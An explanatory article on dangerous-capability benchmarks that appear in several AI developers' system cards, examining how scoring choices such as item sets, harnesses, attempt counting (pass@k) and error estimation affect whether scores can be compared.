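# Benchmarks shared across AI developers' system cards, and whether their scores can be compared

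## What a benchmark score in a system card is

A system card is a document an AI developer publishes with a new model to report what the model can do and how the developer tested its safety. Some companies call it a model card or a model report, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) treats the three terms as synonyms. The cards cover many topics, which in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 include weapons, hacking, child safety and election integrity.

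The results include scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers write many of these tests themselves, but a few, including the Virology Capabilities Test, LAB-Bench, Cybench, RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, appear in several companies' cards. A higher score on the same test can mean that one company's model is better at virology or hacking than another's, depending on how each company arrived at its number.

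### Why developers run these tests

All five tests concern capabilities that could cause serious harm. In biology, a model that is good at troubleshooting laboratory work could help an untrained person make a pathogen. In cybersecurity, a model that finds and exploits software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. A model that can do AI research could speed up the development of its successors, perhaps so much that people can't keep up with checking them.

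AI developers set out which safeguards each level of capability requires. The levels in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) are High and Critical. A model at Critical in cybersecurity could, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. Anthropic distinguishes help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from help with novel ones (CB-2). When a developer rules a capability in or out, it is concluding that a model has or has not reached such a level.

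Benchmarks are much better at ruling out a dangerous capability than at showing that a model has one. Ho and Berg (2025) looked at the biology tests of eight companies in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They argue that a poor score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a strong score is ambiguous because written questions leave out so much of what a real attempt would involve. That seems right, though a poor score is reassuring only if the developer tried hard to get a better one. Anthropic followed the same logic with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It turned on stricter protections, a step it called precautionary, because it could no longer clearly rule out the danger.

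A single score rarely determines how a developer classifies a model's risk. OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship in July 2026, as High in biology although the model cleared the company's marker on the virology test but missed its marker on ProtocolQA, a part of LAB-Bench. In cybersecurity, OpenAI ruled out Critical for Sol by having it attack widely used, hardened software. It then ruled out Critical for two smaller models because they did worse than Sol on simpler tests, so it based this safety conclusion on a comparison of scores. OpenAI has since classified GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity and High for AI self-improvement, in a card that the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It is often unclear how a score affects these classifications. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi complains that Anthropic needs to make clear what kind of higher number would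 have triggered its next biology threshold.

### The five tests

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risk, made the virology test, and FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for biology, made LAB-Bench. A Stanford team made Cybench (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, *Cybench*, 2024). METR, a nonprofit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, made RE-Bench. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the last of the five, a cleaned-up version of an academic test.

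| Test | Maker and year | Items | Format | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | SecureBio, 2025 | 350 in OpenAI's 2026 run | Laboratory troubleshooting; identify every true statement | 36 virologists, mean 22.1% |
| LAB-Bench | FutureHouse, 2024 | 108 in OpenAI's run of ProtocolQA, one of several subsets | Multiple choice on protocols, sequences and figures; OpenAI uses short answers | For OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA, 19 PhD scientists, 80th percentile 54% |
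| Cybench | Stanford team, 2024 | 40 | Hacking exercises in a Linux environment; find a secret string | Time of the first human team to solve each item, from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes |
| RE-Bench | METR, 2024 | 7 | Open-ended machine-learning engineering, marked on the quality of the result | Scores of experts given eight hours |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI and the makers of SWE-bench, 2024 | 500 | Fix a reported issue in real software; hidden tests decide | No measured score; developers' estimates of how long a fix takes |

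An item is one question or task in a benchmark. A human baseline is the score of people, usually experts, on the same test under stated conditions. The last column gives an idea of how much those conditions vary. The virologists answered questions in their own sub-fields and could use the internet. The Cybench figures are competition times, which can't be converted into the percentage a typical security professional would score. Percentages can also mislead if the people and the model took different versions of the test. Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google DeepMind's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and noted that the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than the model.

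A baseline becomes less informative as models pass it and approach the maximum score. A benchmark is saturated when models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. This can happen quickly. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40% to over 80% in one year. OpenAI uses the term more loosely when it suggests saturation as a possible reason why GPT-5.6 Sol scored below its predecessor on an in-house troubleshooting test of 156 items, since Sol scored only 48%. Chance, which OpenAI also mentions, is the likelier reason unless a large share of the items have bad answer keys.

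Contamination is the presence of test items, or their answers, in a model's training data. It raises a score without improving the ability the test is meant to measure. SWE-bench Verified consists of public code and public discussion of it, and OpenAI conceded at the launch that models trained on internet text had probably been trained on the items already. Zhang and colleagues took Cybench's items from competitions held between 2022 and 2024. Nearly half came out after December 2023, when the training data ended for all but one of the models they tested. This protects against contamination only for a time, because the items are public and newer models train on newer data. Keeping test items secret protects against it for longer. NIST, the US standards institute, has started a programme that tests models on data they cannot have been trained on, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model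 Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

### From one item to a percentage

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5% on the virology test, equivalent to about 194 of the 350 items. Several choices go into a score like this, and each can change the result.

One is the item set, since developers do not always run the whole test. For CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 items because it had trouble getting the rest to work on its systems. A model that solved 30 of those 34 would score 88%, but on the full test it could score anywhere from 75% to 90%, depending on how it did on the other six. Leaving out a smaller share of the items matters less. The research institute Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that its own runs use 484 of the 500 items, which can shift a score by about three points at most. A developer can also replace the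 items and keep the test's name. OpenAI's current in-house set of hacking exercises has 63 items, picked because an earlier model mostly failed them, so a score on it is hardly comparable with the scores in OpenAI's older cards.

A score also depends on the question format. Each virology item describes a laboratory problem and then lists four to ten statements. In the multiple-response format, the model earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Guessing rarely works, because there are 15 possible non-empty selections with four statements and 1,023 with ten. In the single-select format, the model picks one correct answer, so a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. The choice of format can hide a real difference between models. Reed and colleagues point out that two OpenAI models tied in single-select but came out nine points apart in multiple-response.

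The tester then puts the item to the model. The prompt may include hints. On CVE-Bench, for example, a tester can describe the flaw to be exploited or leave the model to find it. Many models also have a setting for how long they reason before answering. OpenAI now plots scores against that setting, so a single figure taken from the plot is the score at only one setting.

For tests in which the model acts as well as answers, the harness usually matters more than the wording of the prompt. The harness is the software around the model during a test: its prompts, tools, memory, and limits on time and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The standard Cybench harness, for example, shows the model only its opening instructions and its last three steps. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the original SWE-bench, ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending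 on the harness. Changing the harness can also change the ranking of models, because it doesn't affect them all equally. When Zhang and colleagues gave models a fuller terminal or web search, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than with the standard harness and GPT-4o did worse.

Elicitation is everything a tester does to draw out a model's best performance on a test. Too little of it makes a model look weaker than it is, but repeatedly adjusting prompts on the same items used for the final score fits the prompts to those items and inflates the score. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, recommends tuning on most of the items and reporting results on the remaining 20 to 30%. On Cybench, that would leave 8 to 12 items, which is very few for calculating a percentage.

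A model can also refuse a question it could answer correctly. How often it refuses depends on whether the tester has switched off its safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous biology. Suppose a model answers 60 items out of 100 correctly, gets 15 wrong and refuses 25. Its plain score is 60%. Its refusal-corrected score, which is its accuracy on the items it answered, is 80%. Counting every refusal as a success gives 85%. OpenAI does this on one of its biology tests to avoid underestimating the model. On that test, the adjustment raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, from 65% to 83.8%.

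Models give different answers to the same item on different tries, so testers often let them make several attempts, and the score depends heavily on how testers count those attempts. Pass@1 is the average chance that a single attempt succeeds, so a model that succeeds at an item half the time has a pass@1 of 50% on it. Over ten attempts, the same model will almost certainly succeed at least once, and a tester who counts one success as a solve records 100%.

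The last step is to mark the attempts and average the marks. Software can check a selection of statements against a key, but a short written answer needs a judge, often another model, whose strictness affects the score. The score also depends on whether partial credit is given. Cybench splits each item into intermediate questions, and in one run GPT-4o answered four of the five questions on an item correctly, including the last, which asked for the secret string. That run scores 80% if every question counts and 100% if only the last one does.

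### When two scores can be compared

Two published scores can be compared directly when the developers ran the same items, followed the same procedure from format to averaging, and got scores that differ by more than the error in them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reports its own score of 55.5% and SecureBio's score of 53.5% in the same system card. The procedures differed, because SecureBio tested pre-release versions of the model and a variant that OpenAI calls "railfree", with the biological content filters off, and the 53.5% is from its strongest configuration. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a measured score, is about 2.7 points for a score near 55% on 350 independent items, so a two-point difference would be unremarkable even if everything else had matched.

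People disagree about what "the same procedure" should require. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science holds that testers should always mark outputs in the same way but may have good reason to obtain them in different ways, since testers learn little about what a model can do from a prompt that suits it badly. This is surely correct when a developer wants to rule a capability out, because the developer then needs the model's best performance, with whatever harness brings it out. But when two developers each publish a best effort, the gap between the scores reflects both the difference between the models and the difference in effort. A shared harness removes the difference in effort, but risks favouring whichever model it suits. Neither approach helps if one model trained on the benchmark's items and the other did not.

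No settled convention leads developers to make the same choices. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the early 2026 call for comments on its draft guidance, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Whether two scores meet the conditions for comparison therefore has to be established case by case, from several kinds of evidence.

Developers' own measurements show how a model performed in one company's set-up, and they are most useful for comparing that company's models with one another. But OpenAI warns that its scores for earlier models come from recent snapshots and may differ from those in earlier cards. Statistical methods can estimate how large a gap chance alone could produce, and NIST has tried one on the results of 22 models, but they cannot be used to tell whether two companies used different harnesses.

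In a controlled rerun, one team runs many models on the same items in the same way, so differences in score come mostly from the models. The SWE-bench team keeps a separate "Bash Only" ranking for this purpose, because its main ranking mixes simple agents with elaborate systems that make several attempts and review them. However, a rerun only shows how the models perform in that team's harness, which may not be the best one for any of them.

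Audits of system cards show which of these choices developers disclosed, but they cannot recover what a developer left out. Other audits examine the test items, where a fault affects every company's score. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 items from the original SWE-bench and discarded 68.3% of them based on those reviews, mostly because the descriptions were vague or the hidden tests could reject a correct fix. Epoch AI now labels the resulting set, SWE-bench Verified, "Flawed" as well.

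## How outside benchmarks came to appear in several developers' cards

Nobody seems to have chosen the five tests as a set. Each maker released its test separately, and each developer adopted, altered or ignored it one card at a time. Anyone could download LAB-Bench or Cybench, and a British government institute gave away software that made Cybench easier to run. The virology test reached companies through an industry body.

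### Public releases

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which is not among the five, was an early test that spread this way. It consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Nathaniel Li and colleagues released it in March 2024 for research on unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model after training. A researcher runs the questions before and after the removal and hopes the score falls. Multiple choice suits this work because software can easily mark the answers. It is less suited to a system card, because a model can pick the right fact from a list and still be unable to help someone whose experiment has failed.

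Developers reported WMDP scores anyway, including in three cards from xAI, which makes the Grok models: the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) and the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). The biology score was 87% for Grok 4, 91% for Grok 4.20 and 90% for Grok 4.6, against a human baseline of 61%. The chemistry score rose from 83% to 90% and then fell to 85%. The cybersecurity score had more room to rise, but it also levelled off, at 91% and then 90%. Scores that stop rising around 90% while a company's models keep improving elsewhere suggest that the test is near its ceiling. That ceiling may be below 100% if some answers in the key are wrong.

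Developers adopted LAB-Bench in different forms. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic ran the four subsets it thought most relevant to expert-level skill, which cover scientific figures, laboratory protocols, DNA sequences and cloning. xAI ran all of these except DNA sequences for Grok 4.20. OpenAI used only ProtocolQA and rewrote its items as short-answer questions to make the test harder and more realistic. In August 2026 xAI added an open-ended ProtocolQA, so the altered version seems to be spreading, though xAI does not say whether its items or marking match OpenAI's.

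### The Frontier Model Forum

Developers shared the virology test more privately. In the Claude Opus 4.5 card, from November 2025, Anthropic describes it as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum", a non-profit through which the large AI developers exchange findings on safety and security. Sharing a test this way lets competitors run it without publishing the questions, which helps prevent contamination.

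SecureBio, which made the test, has commercial arrangements with developers too. *2025 in Review*, by Mueller and Donoughe (2026), who both work at SecureBio, reports that it licenses tests to several leading developers. The review also lists grants from the "Foundation Model Forum", which is almost certainly the Frontier Model Forum. If so, an association of AI developers helps to fund an organisation that tests their models. The grants supported work such as research on AI agents and operational security, and SecureBio has other funders. This lessens the conflict of interest, but SecureBio is still not wholly independent of the companies whose models it assesses.

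The Forum does not seem to have settled how companies should run the test. OpenAI uses the multiple-response format, which it describes as "SecureBio's preferred settings", and Anthropic used it for Claude Opus 4.5 too. But xAI ran only the text questions on Grok 4, and Google DeepMind used an easier version for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's set has 350 questions, while TakeOverBench, a website that tracks dangerous AI capabilities, lists 322 on its page *Biological weapons development*.

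TakeOverBench chose the virology test because developers share it, which it says makes the test "closer to an agreed cross-lab measurement standard" than the alternatives. It then ranks ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in one list. Its description of the test is reasonable, but sharing the questions does not make the scores comparable. Scores that SecureBio produces itself are probably safer to rank. SecureBio tests some models before their release, and in one case it reported that a model had outscored every other model it had tested on virology.

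### Ready-made code

A developer that has a benchmark's questions may still need to do a lot of engineering to run it. A hacking exercise, for example, needs a computing environment and a harness. Inspect, a free framework from the UK AI Security Institute, supplies much of this software, and xAI used it to run all 40 Cybench items on Grok 4. OpenAI had difficulty getting all of CVE-Bench to run on its own systems, which suggests that ready-made code can save a lot of work.

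Common code removes some of the differences between two companies' runs, but each company still chooses its own elicitation methods and how to count attempts. A company can also stop using it. By August 2026 xAI was running its hacking tests in Grok Build, its own coding agent. That may well raise a Grok model's scores, but it makes them harder to compare with other companies' scores.

### Which cards include which tests

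In the table below, "used" means the developer ran the test but did not say how much of it, and "none" means the test is not on the developer's list of tests in that area. An empty cell does not indicate whether the developer ran the test. The entries for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro come from the audit by Reed and colleagues, who abbreviate one of Google's tests as "WMD", almost certainly WMDP.

| Card | Virology test | LAB-Bench | Cybench | SWE-bench Verified | WMDP |
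|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3, April 2025 | | Part: ProtocolQA | | | |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Altered: easier version | | | | Used |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Used | Used | | | |
| xAI, Grok 4, August 2025 | Part: text questions | None | Full | None | Used |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Used | Part: four subsets | | Used, plus a subset of 45 long tasks | None |
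| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.6, February 2026 | Used | Part: FigQA | Used | Used, plus a hard subset | None |
| xAI, Grok 4.20, April 2026 | Used | Part: three subsets | Used | None | Used |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Used | | | | |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Used: 350 items | Altered: 108 ProtocolQA items | None | | None |
| xAI, Grok 4.6, August 2026 | Used | Part, plus an altered ProtocolQA | None | None | Used |
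| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | | | None | None | |

The entry for Claude Fable 5 comes from a changelog in which Anthropic (2026) credits the Center for AI Safety with contributing to its virology evaluation.

RE-Bench has no column because it barely appears in these cards. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 on two in-house suites of AI research tasks, and xAI tested Grok 4.6 on three in-house sets.

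Meta has no row, but Mueller and Donoughe list it among five companies that have cited SecureBio's tests, along with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Their count is weaker evidence of a shared benchmark than it may seem, because it covers all of SecureBio's tests, not just the virology test, and includes citations in risk frameworks, where a company may name a test without publishing a score.

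### Why some tests spread

The best-supported explanation is that developers pick tests that match their account of how harm would happen. OpenAI thinks one of the main obstacles for a novice trying to make a biological weapon is learning laboratory work, especially the tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. The virology test and ProtocolQA both measure whether a model can identify what went wrong in an experiment. xAI prioritizes biology over other dangers because it sees the greatest potential scale of harm there, and it lists more dangerous-capability tests for biology than for any other area.

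RE-Bench appears in few system cards for the same reason. The threshold in Anthropic's policy is whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. xAI builds tests from its own engineers' daily work, such as debugging large training runs. A company's own tasks can represent its research better than RE-Bench's seven can, but outsiders can't compare the results with another company's.

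An expert baseline also helps a benchmark spread, because it gives developers an obvious place to set a threshold. Anthropic mentions human baselines as an advantage of LAB-Bench, and OpenAI collected a new one for its rewritten ProtocolQA. But developers can set different thresholds from the same baseline. For virology, Anthropic used the experts' mean score of 22.1%, while OpenAI used 31%, its estimate of an 80th-percentile expert's score. Benchmarks can also spread without a baseline. xAI reported Cybench results for Grok 4 and Grok 4.20 without a human score, and SWE-bench Verified has never had one.

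The virology test came to appear in several developers' cards even though it was not too hard for models when it came out. Anthropic says in *Frontier Red Team* that Claude went from below the expert baseline to comfortably above it within a year. By TakeOverBench's figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, about two months before SecureBio published the test, scored 31%. So before any of the cards in the table appeared, the test could no longer rule out danger by Anthropic's own threshold. It was still useful for comparing models because their scores were far from 100%.

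There is less evidence that cost and licensing mattered. Of the five benchmarks, the virology test has the widest documented use, although it comes from an organisation that charges developers for licences, and RE-Bench has the narrowest, although METR released it publicly. Developers also pay for studies that must cost far more than running a benchmark. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had PhD-level experts spend up to four days working out how to reconstruct a virus, some with the model's help and some without. Low cost may still partly explain why xAI keeps reporting WMDP long after it stopped being informative.

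Another reason is that a test becomes more useful to each developer as others report it. Ho and Berg point out that benchmarks are the only evaluations that are easy to compare across companies, and developers do make these comparisons. For CyberGym, a test of exploiting known software flaws, xAI copied rivals' scores from their system cards because the released versions of those models would have refused some tasks. Anthropic also takes most of its figures for other companies' models from published results.

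At least one safety conclusion depended on such a comparison. Grok 4.20 solved 53% of Cybench, and xAI argued that because the model "does not exceed the current frontier of capabilities", it did not substantially increase the risk from hacking. The argument depends on other companies' Cybench scores, and on those companies having run the test in much the same way as xAI. Even if they did, matching other frontier models is reassuring only if those models are safe.

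### How developers replaced them

Anthropic cut back its use of LAB-Bench while xAI added the benchmark to its cards. Anthropic had used it to rule out dangerous capability, with the threshold set at human-level performance on all four subsets. It lost most of its value for that purpose in late 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 beat the human baseline on every subset except FigQA, which tests the reading of scientific figures. Three months later, FigQA was the only part of LAB-Bench left in the Claude Sonnet 4.6 card, and Anthropic had moved it to the section on general capabilities. Anthropic doesn't give a reason, and it tested Sonnet in less detail than its strongest models, but the pattern is what one would expect if it was dropping subsets that models had already passed. xAI's card for Grok 4, from August 2025, has no LAB-Bench results, but its cards for Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.6 include some.

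Cybench went out of use during 2026. Anthropic still ran it in February, but said that Sonnet 4.6 was close to saturating the company's hacking tests and repeated a warning from its previous card that it could no longer use its current benchmarks to track progress. In May, the card for Claude Opus 4.8 included some cybersecurity benchmarks that Anthropic had not used in a system card before. By September, Cybench was no longer on Anthropic's list of hacking tests.

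xAI dropped Cybench between April and August without explaining why. Saturation is a poor explanation, since Grok 4.20 had failed almost half the items. A likely reason, though there may be others, is that Cybench had become less useful for comparison as rivals moved on to other tests.

By early 2026, models had also become hard to compare on SWE-bench Verified. In a table Anthropic published in February, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 all scored between 79.6% and 80.9%, a difference of about six or seven items out of 500. In September, Anthropic listed results for SWE-bench Pro and two other variants, but not for Verified.

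The virology test stayed in use longer. SecureBio researcher Cai (2025) described many biology tests as "pretty much saturated" in the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, but OpenAI and xAI were still reporting the virology test in the summer of 2026. SecureBio has also built further tests that it keeps private, including one on molecular biology and one on human pathogens.

New shared benchmarks are already replacing older ones. ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which test whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, appear in both OpenAI's July 2026 card and Anthropic's September card. OpenAI uses them to compare models and attaches no risk threshold to either. CVE-Bench appears in the cards of OpenAI and xAI. In biology, OpenAI and Anthropic both report a test in which a model predicts whether altered versions of a virus shell will package properly. OpenAI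 credits this test to the company Dyno Therapeutics.

xAI and Anthropic both report scores on the coding benchmarks DeepSWE, FrontierCode and CursorBench. Outside companies ran all six coding tests in xAI's August card, which should make the scores easier to compare. For DeepSWE, however, the card lists the best available score for each rival model, from either its developer's card or an outside evaluator, so the comparison can still mix scores from different procedures.

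## Counting attempts and estimating error

Two developers can run the same items in the same harness and still publish very different percentages if one gives the model a single try at each item and the other gives it thirty. Scores also vary by chance, even when developers count attempts the same way. A reader can estimate the size of both effects from the number of items, the number of attempts and the score.

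### Five ways to count attempts

If a model solves an item with probability p on each independent attempt, its pass@1 on that item is p. A tester can estimate p from one attempt or from the average of many, and extra attempts make the estimate steadier without changing its meaning. When OpenAI reports "pass@1 over 3 rollouts" for CVE-Bench, the figure still estimates how often the model succeeds in a single attempt.

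Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An item that a model solves one time in ten has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@10 of about 65%.

A model that solves an item with probability p succeeds on all k attempts with probability p^k. If it solves the item 90% of the time, it will succeed ten times in a row only 35% of the time. This measure suits jobs where a single failure is harmful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies it to defence, counting the model as successful against an attacker with n tries only if it stays safe in all n. The defence score is therefore one minus the attacker's pass@n. If the attacker gets through at least once 20% of the time, the defence scores 80%.

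In best-of-n, the model makes n attempts and a scoring function selects one. The result depends on what information the scoring function uses. If it uses the benchmark's own grading, best-of-n is the same as pass@n on a pass-or-fail item, and on tasks scored on a scale, such as RE-Bench's, it is the highest of the n scores. If the model has to pick its own best answer, the result may be hardly better than a single attempt.

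Consensus@k scores the most common answer in k attempts, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer to select one. The score can be higher or lower than pass@1. For example, a model might pick the right option on a multiple-choice question 40% of the time. If the other 60% of its answers are split evenly among three wrong options, the right option will nearly always win a vote over many attempts. If 50% of its answers go to one wrong option, that option will nearly always win, and adding attempts makes the error more likely.

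### Estimating pass@k

A tester does not know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from the number of attempts at an item, n, and the number of successes, c. The obvious method is to substitute c/n for p in the formula. This underestimates pass@k on average because the curve of 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result by less than an equally large underestimate lowers it.

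Mark Chen and colleagues gave the standard correction in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021):

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is zero if b is larger than a. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a short proof that the estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k of the n attempts, and C(n − c, k) of these picks contain only failures. The formula therefore gives the share of picks that contain at least one success. Each pick consists of k independent attempts, so its chance of containing a success is pass@k. The expected value of the share is therefore also pass@k.

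Suppose a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts and the tester wants pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%. The more obvious method, which assumes each of the five attempts has a 30% chance of success, gives 1 − 0.7^5, or 83.2%.

The bias of the obvious method makes scores harder to compare because it shrinks as n grows. A developer who uses this method can raise a model's score just by running more attempts. Chen and colleagues found that some bias remains even when n is more than five times k.

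The corrected formula needs at least k attempts per item, as does any other unbiased estimate of pass@k. The expected value of an estimate based on n attempts is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while pass@k is a polynomial of degree k, so three attempts per item cannot give an unbiased estimate of pass@10. With exactly k attempts the formula still works, but it gives each item either 0 or 1, which is a noisy estimate. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) therefore lists a reasonably large n as one of the formula's two critical assumptions.

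The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. In MLE-Bench Revised, OpenAI's collection of machine-learning competitions, an agent may submit up to three solutions and sees its score on the test data after each one. The formula does not apply to these submissions because they are steps of a single attempt with feedback.

### How the count can reverse a ranking

In a hypothetical test of 40 tasks, Model A always solves the same 20 tasks and never solves the others, while Model B solves each task with probability 0.3.

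| Count | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 50% | 30% |
| Pass@2 | 50% | 51% |
| Pass@10 | 50% | 97% |
| Success on all 10 attempts | 50% | Under 0.001% |

Model A is well ahead when each model gets a single attempt, but Model B is ahead when they get two or more. Both rankings are correct, and the better choice depends on whether the user needs the first attempt to succeed or can keep trying until one does.

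*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) explains that a benchmark's pass@k is an average of separate curves, one for each item. Two models with the same pass@1 can therefore have very different curves. A model with a pass@1 of 50% can have a pass@10 anywhere from 50%, if it either always or never solves each item, to 99.9%, if it solves every item half the time. So a reader can't convert one company's pass@1 into a pass@10 to compare with another's, except within limits that are usually too wide to be useful.

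Real models fall somewhere between A and B, and counting the challenges they solve at least once can still hide how often they fail. For OpenAI, the AI security company Irregular ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 22 hacking challenges. Both models solved all 22 at least once, which gives each a score of 100%. But Sol's average success rate was 56% on the challenges about evading detection, compared with 98% on simulated network attacks. The test is saturated as a measure of whether these models can succeed at least once, but it can still measure improvements in reliability.

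### Which counts developers use

The table gives the counts that three developers describe in the text of their cards. SEC-bench Pro, in OpenAI's row, tests how well models find flaws in the engines that run JavaScript in web browsers.

| Card | Hacking tests | Biology tests | AI-research tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Pass@30; average pass@1 for Cybench | "Max of 5" for long virology tasks; mean score for the virology test | Highest of 30 attempts in most tests; average of 10 for the hard subset of SWE-bench Verified |
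| OpenAI, GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Pass@1 for CVE-Bench (three attempts per item) and SEC-bench Pro; everything achieved in any of five attempts for ExploitBench | No number of attempts for the virology test or ProtocolQA | Up to three scored submissions per attempt in MLE-Bench Revised |
| xAI, Grok 4, August 2025 | "Unguided success rate" for Cybench, with no number of attempts | Accuracy, with no number of attempts | No tests in this area |

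The number of attempts behind a score varies almost as much within each company as between companies. Anthropic switches from pass@30 to pass@1 within its hacking section. OpenAI's ExploitBench figure is close to a pass@5 with partial credit, because if one run reaches the faulty code and another leaks a memory address, the model gets credit for both.

OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts it made at the virology test, but it must have averaged several unless it dropped some items. Its score of 55.5% doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 350, since 194 gives 55.4% and 195 gives 55.7%.

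Anthropic also selects among snapshots of a model, saved at different points in training. For its automated biology tests, it reports the highest score that any snapshot reached. This is deliberately cautious, but the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, a bias that doesn't arise when a company tests only the final model. Suppose five snapshots are equally good at a 350-item test, their chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items, and each gets one attempt per item. The best of the five will on average score about 2.5 points above their true level.

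Taking the highest of 30 attempts can have a larger effect. On one forecasting task, Claude Opus 4.6 beat the human baseline in one of 30 trials, and Anthropic counted the threshold as crossed. That rule is sensible for a warning threshold, but it would be a poor basis for saying that one company's model forecasts better than another's, unless the other company also ran 30 trials.

### Whether attackers can retry

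The case for counting many attempts is that an attacker can usually try again. Someone with a copy of a vulnerable program can run a model against it repeatedly and see at once when an exploit works. For this attacker, pass@1 is much too low an estimate of the chance of success.

Repeated attempts also make failure more informative. If a model fails an item once, its true success rate could still be as high as 95%, at 95% confidence. If it fails 30 times in a row, the rate is unlikely to be above 10%. This is a good reason to use pass@30 to rule out a capability, though a rate just under 10% would be more than enough for an attacker who can try a thousand times.

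Pass@10 can overstate how much a model helps an attacker, because the attacker often can't tell which attempt succeeded. Suppose a novice asks a model ten times why a virus culture died and gets ten different answers, three of them right. If the novice picks one at random, the chance of success is 30%, the same as with a single attempt. Testing all ten in the laboratory might take months. Scoring this as a success under pass@10 assumes that the novice can recognise the right answer, which is a large part of what the novice lacks.

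Retrying can also be risky in hacking, where results are easier to check. OpenAI chose pass@1 for CVE-Bench partly because defenders look for large-scale repeated attempts, so a model that succeeds consistently can more easily avoid detection. Anthropic, which uses pass@30, concedes that success over many attempts may not directly help novices who need the model to do everything, but says experts could still benefit from the model's exploration.

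The number of attempts counted should probably depend on the threat. Pass@k with a large k suits attacks on software that the attacker has a copy of, where a failed attempt has few consequences and success is obvious. Pass@1 suits laboratory advice, perhaps reported alongside consensus@k, since a novice can ask several times and use the most common answer. By this standard, Anthropic's "max of 5" for long virology tasks overstates what most attackers would get, although it is defensible as a ceiling. A developer who has run 30 attempts can report pass@k for every k from 1 to 30 instead of choosing one.

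### Error from the items and error from the runs

A score would come out differently if the tester ran the same items again, and differently again if the benchmark's makers had happened to write other items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates these two sources of error. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the items in a test as a random sample from an unlimited supply of similar ones. The variance of the overall score, which is the square of its standard error, is then

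(V_items + V_runs / K) / n

where n is the number of items and K the number of attempts at each. V_items is the variance of p from item to item. V_runs is the average over the items of p(1 − p), the variance of a single pass-or-fail attempt.

Models A and B are the two extremes. Model A always gets the same result on the same task, so all its error comes from the choice of tasks. Its standard error on 40 tasks is 7.9 points, however many times the tester repeats the test. Model B is equally likely to pass every task, so all its error comes from random variation between attempts. Its standard error is 7.2 points with one attempt per task and 2.3 with ten.

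Miller considers a middle case in which p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. V_items is then 1/12 and V_runs is 1/6. A second attempt at each item cuts the variance by a third, and four attempts cut it by half. Even unlimited attempts would cut it by only two thirds, because the variance from the items remains. A common mistake is to treat 40 items with 30 attempts each as 1,200 independent results. At 50% accuracy, this gives a standard error of 1.4 points, but the true one could be close to 8.

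Some testers remove the run-to-run error by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. Miller advises against this. At temperature zero, a true-or-false item that the model gets right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right. Repeated runs now give the same results, but scores vary more from item to item. In Miller's example, the variance from the items triples.

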